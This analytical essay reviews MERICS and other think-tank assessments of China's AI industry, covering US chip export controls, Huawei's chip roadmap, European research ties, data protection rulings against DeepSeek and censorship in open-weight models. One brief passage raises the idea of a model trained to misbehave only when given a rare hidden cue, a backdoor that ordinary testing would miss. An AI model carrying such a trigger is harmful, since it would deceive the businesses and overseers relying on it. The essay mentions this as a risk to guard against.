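Chang and colleagues also cite a test of how well Chinese companies could serve a good model. In February 2025 the SuperCLUE benchmarking group tested R1 on 18 Chinese platforms, some free and some paid. Since all the platforms offered the same model, differences between them should mostly reflect the hosting. Many answers were slow, broke off or never came. The American companies Perplexity and together.ai did best, and ByteDance's VolcEngine led the Chinese hosts. Chang and colleagues took the American lead as a sign of how much access to advanced chips matters.

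US export controls could plausibly have slowed the Chinese platforms, but the test can't show that they did. Answers can be slow because of too few chips, poor software or heavy traffic, and the test took place in February 2025, at the height of the rush to try DeepSeek. The MERICS report does not give the number or type of chips behind each platform. The follow-up test in March did not include American hosts, so it could not show whether the Chinese ones had caught up.

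Companies' own behaviour is somewhat better evidence. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time in early 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing power far more likely. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. In the same article, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said that the export controls had limited Chinese laboratories' computing power and that "they talk about it all the time".

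American companies run out of chips too, as OpenAI did in early 2025 when it had to limit use of GPT-4.5. A halt after a popular launch therefore doesn't prove that export controls caused it, especially at a startup with much less money than OpenAI. But an American company can order more of the best chips and wait for them, while Moonshot cannot legally buy them for use in China.

### The H200 and Huawei's plan for 2031

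In a March 2026 MERICS comment, Chang also argued that the H200 orders Beijing had approved for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent showed that leading developers still needed Nvidia chips "to keep pace", despite claims of progress at home. Beijing was steering smaller companies, whose needs were less urgent, towards Chinese chips. She expected it to keep balancing the leading developers' need for Nvidia chips with its support for Chinese ones.

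Chang was right about the companies, which asked for American chips even though it was politically awkward. Her phrase "reality check" describes the government less well, because Beijing later held back most of the imports. Companies that had hoped for a large share of the 400,000 approved chips got about 10,000 each. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in models to protect Chinese chipmakers.

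Those chipmakers also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to produce the smallest transistors efficiently. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and China cannot buy them. In 2026 Huawei presented a way to do without them, which it called the Tau Scaling Law. Tau stands for the time a signal takes to travel between transistors. Huawei wants to shorten that time by stacking chips and connecting them more closely, and hopes to match the 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031.

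MERICS's *Europe China 360°* (2026), a briefing of 10 July, called this a messaging tool built on techniques that TSMC and others already use widely. It took the plan as a sign that Huawei does not expect to get EUV machines before 2031. That inference is reasonable, although Huawei could publish such a plan and still hope to get the machines. A month earlier, Brookings had cited the same technology as a reason China no longer needs American chips. TSMC plans to start production at that level in 2028, and Huawei would reach it three years later even on its own schedule, which experts doubt.

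### The case against the controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared in the same week as Arcesati's comment and reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because "scarcity fosters innovation". Chinese engineers had to use their chips carefully, while American companies with plenty of chips had little reason to. The commentary considered it inevitable that China would also learn to make advanced chips, which would give it both the computing power and the better methods. When Kimi K3 came out, analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) likewise thought it showed the limits of the controls.

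CSIS had three replies to the scarcity argument. First, American laboratories were also pursuing efficiency to save money, and DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. Second, the argument leaves out how much further China would have got with more chips. Third, Nvidia could not meet world demand, so every chip it sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. CSIS also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

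DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips. This weakens the idea that a shortage of chips gives China a lasting advantage.

McGuire replied by comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's published chip plans. He found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its current one. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, far more than most estimates, the total computing power it produced would fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's. Three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

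This is strong evidence that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia soon. It is weaker evidence about Chinese models, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies had stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad. McGuire also thought that Beijing was "almost certainly" refusing the H20 to negotiate for something better. But when the US offered the H200, Beijing restricted that too. Brookings' explanation from June 2026 fits events better: after the policy changes on the H20, Beijing no longer trusted the US as a supplier and was willing to accept somewhat worse models while its own chip industry grew.

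The same commentary, although critical of the export controls, accepts that they slow China down for now and attributes the gap of several months between Chinese and American models to them. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a lead of a few months is worth losing the Chinese market and strengthening China's push to replace American chips.

### What China would have built with more chips

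A good Chinese model isn't enough to show whether the controls work. Their effect is the difference between the models China has and the models it would have had with free access to chips, and only the first can be observed. Kimi K3, for example, is compatible with three possibilities. Without the controls, Chinese models might have been level with American ones, in which case the controls caused all of today's lag. They might have been just as far behind anyway, in which case the controls achieved nothing. Or Chinese engineers might have been lazier with more chips, in which case the controls helped them.

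A rough calculation shows how misleading a lag in months can be. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that the computing power available for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms made it go three times as far each year. Together that is a 13.8-fold improvement. If a company always has to make do with a fixed fraction of its competitors' effective computing power, its lag is:

lag in years = log(handicap) / log(13.8)

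A twofold disadvantage in computing power produces a lag of about three months, a fourfold one about six, and a tenfold one between ten and eleven. Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, which CSIS attributes to their using H800s instead of H100s. That would mean a lag of three to six months, close to what Raschka and Epoch AI measured in late 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since Liang was talking about older chips and the growth rates date from before 2025. But a company can be severely short of computing power and still be only a few months behind, because the field moves so fast.

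A sudden change in chip supply would be better evidence of whether export controls hold back Chinese AI than another strong Chinese model. Such a change may have begun in November 2026, when the US moved to block Chinese companies from using Nvidia's latest chips remotely. The Diffusion Framework was partly meant to close this gap in the controls. If Chinese laboratories have depended heavily on rented chips, and the US enforces the ban, their next models should fall further behind.

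## What MERICS concludes for Europe's competitiveness and security

MERICS's first large study of what Chinese AI means for Europe, *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023), focused on researchers. It searched the open database OpenAlex for AI papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland, and found 36,951 in English from 2017 to 2022. British institutions took part in 47 percent of them and German ones in about 12 percent.

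Joint research mattered more to Europe than to China. Between 2017 and 2021, papers written jointly by European and Chinese researchers grew from about 5 to 10 percent of Europe's AI papers, but only from 6 to 8 percent of China's. The 8 percent is too high because the study left out Chinese-language journals, and about four in five papers by Chinese authors appeared only in those journals in 2020. Joint papers with China reached 21 percent of Britain's AI papers. Arcesati and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of dependence on Chinese talent, since many authors at European universities were probably Chinese students and postdocs.

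China also paid for much of the work. In the roughly half of papers that disclosed their funding, Chinese funders made up almost 80 percent of the sources named, and Chinese government programmes alone made up 60 percent. These are shares of acknowledgements, not of papers or money. A paper that names three Chinese funders and one European one counts three times for China, so the figures exaggerate China's role if Chinese authors tend to list more grants.

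The security worry was about the Chinese partners. Arcesati and colleagues counted 16,386 papers with Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with. They called this roughly half of the total, but it is 44 percent, and the partners in their table add up to only about 14,000. Most of those papers involve officially civilian universities, which also work with Europeans on medical and environmental uses of AI, so the partner's name alone doesn't show whether a paper is dangerous. Some papers were clearly a problem. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote sensing images, a task that automated targeting systems have to perform.

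Arcesati and colleagues still opposed a general break in research cooperation with China. Joint European-Chinese papers attracted more citations than purely European ones, and China led in fields such as computer vision. They recommended better advice for researchers, narrow screening of staff in sensitive fields and possibly export controls on some AI software. Advice can work, as it did when a European speech recognition researcher turned down iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that builds surveillance tools for the police, after hearing from security experts. The EU has since gone further and shut Chinese institutions out of large parts of Horizon Europe, its main research programme, as Arcesati (2026) wrote in *EU*, her chapter of a joint report by European think tanks.

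### The policy options of July 2025

With DeepSeek, Europeans could use Chinese AI without working with anyone in China. The MERICS report of July 2025 ended with seven policy options for Europe, each only a few sentences long.

One of MERICS's conclusions was that Europe should decide whether to build Chinese models into its own AI systems. Chang and colleagues asked lawmakers and regulators to remember that Chinese developers must follow the Communist Party's demands on national security and censorship. They didn't say whether Europe should use the models.

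MERICS was clear that Europe should not copy China's attempt to build all three layers of the AI stack at home. Beijing accepts a lot of waste in pursuit of strategic goals, and China's AI chips still trail Nvidia's. Funding figures support this conclusion. The three phases of China's Big Fund for chips total CNY 683 billion, or about EUR 82 billion. *Back to the future*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts InvestAI, the EU's scheme for the whole of AI, at EUR 50 billion.

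Chang and colleagues wrote that data infrastructure probably deserves the "most urgent attention", because Europe lacks the means to spread its own AI products. American cloud companies have vast numbers of chips and users, and China promotes cloud computing as a kind of public infrastructure. Despite that urgency, the report's advice for Europe is thin, recommending only that it "find its own path" and make it easier to attract and keep skilled people.

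The advice on industrial data is more useful. Chang and colleagues expected companies with plenty of chips to keep making the best general-purpose models, but thought smaller models were often better for specialised tasks. A machine builder with years of sensor readings could train a small model to spot faults. It would cost little to run, and competitors couldn't download the data it was trained on. But general models may become good enough at such jobs to make the specialised ones unnecessary. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), in *Challenging US dominance*, a brief for the EU's security studies institute, report that the pace of change already puts companies off, because a better model is likely to be out by the time an application is ready.

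For chips, MERICS advised Europe to use the parts of the supply chain where it is already strong. The obvious one is lithography, where ASML has no rival for the most advanced machines. ECFR suggests a bargain with Washington in which Europe keeps restricting exports of this technology to China and gets an uninterrupted supply of AI chips in return. But the Netherlands had already agreed by 2023 to restrict such exports, so Washington would gain nothing new. Europe would have to threaten to sell the machines to China, and doing so would help the Chinese chipmakers it worries about.

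China has leverage of its own in the chip supply chain. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, and Beijing blocked shipments from Nexperia's plants in China. Nexperia makes simple chips, but it sent 70 to 80 percent of its wafers to China for testing and packaging. European car companies had to cut or stop production, as Arcesati recounts in her 2026 chapter, and Europe's dominance in lithography did not prevent this.

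### AI+ and European industry

In October 2025 MERICS published a comment by Chang whose title called China's AI+ Initiative "a wake-up call for Europe". AI+ is meant to spread AI through the whole economy, so it matters even to European companies that don't sell AI. If Chinese factories and hospitals use AI well sooner than European ones, they can operate at lower cost, regardless of who makes the best model.

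In February 2026, shortly before the National People's Congress approved China's new five-year plan, Arcesati wrote that the countries that successfully put AI to work in the coming years will lead the AI revolution. Beijing wants AI in manufacturing, mining and chemicals because Xi intends to keep the old industries while building new ones. Arcesati draws no conclusion for Europe in her comment, but machinery and chemicals are among Germany's main exports.

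In *China Essentials special issue*, Alexander Brown discussed the party's proposals for the plan and told European businesses to prepare for "ever fiercer competition" in a growing number of sectors. Over ten years, Chinese companies had at least caught up with foreign ones in electric vehicles, wind turbines and machinery. They could also catch up in medicine. China's plan for AI in healthcare calls for specialised models by 2027 and widespread use in primary care by 2030, and MERICS expects such policies to speed up the rise of Chinese drug companies.

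Europe starts from a low level of AI adoption. Fewer than 14 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2024, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share at about 20 percent for 2025. The European Commission put up EUR 1 billion through its Apply AI Strategy to raise that share. These figures cannot be compared directly with China's target of 70 percent by 2027, because they count companies that use AI, while the Chinese number is a signal to officials about how widely AI products should spread.

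She was also sceptical about the returns, since local governments short of cash were joining in and many Chinese AI companies were struggling to make a profit. She suggested judging the programme by output per worker in each industry instead of by the number of robots. Carnegie (2025) argued that AI+ may go more slowly than China's earlier digital booms. Mobile payments and food delivery worked from the start and needed money mainly to grow, whereas AI needs years of development before it works reliably in a particular hospital or factory, and investors in China have become cautious.

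The evidence for the wake-up call mostly shows what Beijing intends. Chinese cars and wind turbines became competitive largely before AI+, and European manufacturers would be under pressure even without it. Still, MERICS is right to focus Europe's attention on how companies use AI, because a European company can rent a good model within minutes but may need years to reorganise its work around it.

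### Dependence on Chinese models

In a June 2026 MERICS comment, Chang also warned that China's strategy of cheap tokens and open weights might quickly make Europe dependent on Chinese models as the basis for its own AI development, with European talent going into improving Chinese systems.

She doesn't explain how this would happen, but a European developer might, for example, adapt Qwen to legal German, write tools for it and publish the results. Alibaba could then use them in its next version, and the developer would have a reason to stay with Qwen. In 2023 MERICS worried about Huawei hiring European scientists for its laboratories in Zurich, Paris and London. With open weights, Chinese companies could benefit from the work of European engineers they have never hired. But if the engineers publish their improvements, European competitors can use them too, so the loss is smaller than when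 a scientist moves to Huawei.

It is hard to tell how dependent European companies already are on Chinese models. Chang's figures are worldwide and include Hugging Face downloads, which also count people who try a model once, and a finding that scientists used Chinese models more than American ones in 2024. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) cites Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China and 43 percent in Russia, and describes its share in the West as low. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers would not appear in those market share figures.

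Caroli (2025), in CSIS's *DeepSeek: A Problem or an Opportunity for Europe?*, reports that Aleph Alpha, a German company that had dropped out of the race to develop models, soon added DeepSeek's to the services it sells to businesses. Eurostat's figure of 20 percent for EU businesses using any AI is also a rough ceiling on the share using Chinese models in 2025. But use may have grown since then, and the figure probably misses employees who use chatbots without telling anyone. This evidence isn't good enough to show whether Europe has become dependent on Chinese models.

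### What happens to the data

The security risks of a Chinese model depend on how people use it. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app or website sends their questions to servers in China, as the company's privacy policy states. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek about this on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it had removed its app from the Italian stores and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The website still worked in Italy, and on 30 January the Garante banned the company from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force a year later.

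Berlin's regulator had less success. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app in Germany or comply with the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The report wasn't binding, and both companies kept the app in their stores.

Christakis and Raj also doubt Berlin's legal argument. Under the European regulators' own guidelines, the rules on transfers abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users, as DeepSeek does. They think the Garante had a stronger argument when it relied on the duty to keep data secure.

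DeepSeek has since improved its privacy policy and appointed a representative in the EU. But the data is still in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had passed the full text of users' questions to a ByteDance company without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers in April 2025.

A company that downloads the weights and runs them on European servers avoids most of this, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot send anything to China by themselves. Caroli nevertheless expected any European restriction on DeepSeek to cover the version that Microsoft hosts. That seems unlikely if the objection is to DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese servers, since Microsoft uses neither.

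The remaining risk is the model's output. Caroli cites tests by the security company Enkrypt AI in which R1 was 11 times as vulnerable as OpenAI's o1 to producing harmful content, and 4.5 times as vulnerable to producing insecure code. Enkrypt has a commercial interest in such findings, but Cisco and another firm reported similar ones. Insecure code is the bigger problem for most businesses, because the flaws end up in their own software. These tests are from early 2025 and don't show how safe newer Chinese models are.

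A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when given a rare cue, which ordinary tests would probably miss. The regulators did not find this in DeepSeek. Such training would matter most if the model worked as an agent with access to a company's files and the internet.

European law only partly covers these risks. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and incident reports for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. V3 used about a third of that, but the Commission's AI Office can impose the same duties on smaller models.

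### Censorship in the weights

Running the model in Europe does not remove opinions it learned in training. Bômont and Rühlig write that DeepSeek's censorship applies only to the online version, though they expect the model itself to reflect the country it comes from. The first claim is too reassuring. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship from the weights. This retraining would have been unnecessary if hosting the model outside China had been enough.

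Perplexity's version also shows an advantage of open weights, since nobody outside OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT in this way. But developers can only correct biases they think to look for. A slightly kinder summary of Chinese trade policy is much harder to notice than a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, and because the training data is secret, nobody outside DeepSeek can check where the slant came from.

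Most customers don't seem to mind the censorship in Chinese models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have proved wrong the many observers who expected in 2023 that censorship would hold Chinese models back abroad. That makes sense for a company that wants help with spreadsheets or code, but censorship is a bigger concern for a newspaper, a school or a ministry.

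### Chinese weights or American services

Bômont and Rühlig see open weights mainly as an opportunity. R1's licence lets anyone use and modify it commercially, so European companies with little money or computing power can build on it. They also want the EU to support European models, and criticise its AI plans for overlooking efficient use of computing power. They think many European applications need only a "good enough" model. The French developer Mistral also welcomed R1 enthusiastically, and took it as proof that companies with fewer chips could compete.

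Chang would answer that Europe merely exchanges one dependence for another. That is partly true, but the two are not equally dangerous. Once a company has downloaded Kimi K3, neither Moonshot nor Beijing can take it back, though they can withhold the next model. The July 2025 report warned that Beijing's support for open models "is not a given" and mentioned reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. The field moves so fast that a company stuck with last year's model would soon notice it was outdated, but the company would have months to find another.

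The US government can suddenly cut off access to American AI models, just as it can block chip exports. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Any European company that had built its products on them had to find a replacement at once, although the interruption was short and other good models were available.

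MERICS's 2025 report had already warned that relying on American hardware could expose Europe to shortages "or even coercion", and that Huawei's chips might be a security risk or breach US export controls. In June 2026 Arcesati wrote that Europeans were rethinking their dependence on American chip designers and cloud companies, though she expected their distrust of Chinese technology to last. Christakis and Raj point out that when European regulators act on that distrust by keeping DeepSeek out, they leave more of the market to American companies.

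Chinese open-weight models do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American hardware, because European data centres would still mostly run them on American chips. But they are useful as a backup. A company that tests its products on both a Chinese open model and an American one can switch if Washington cuts off its access to the American model, without sending any data to China.
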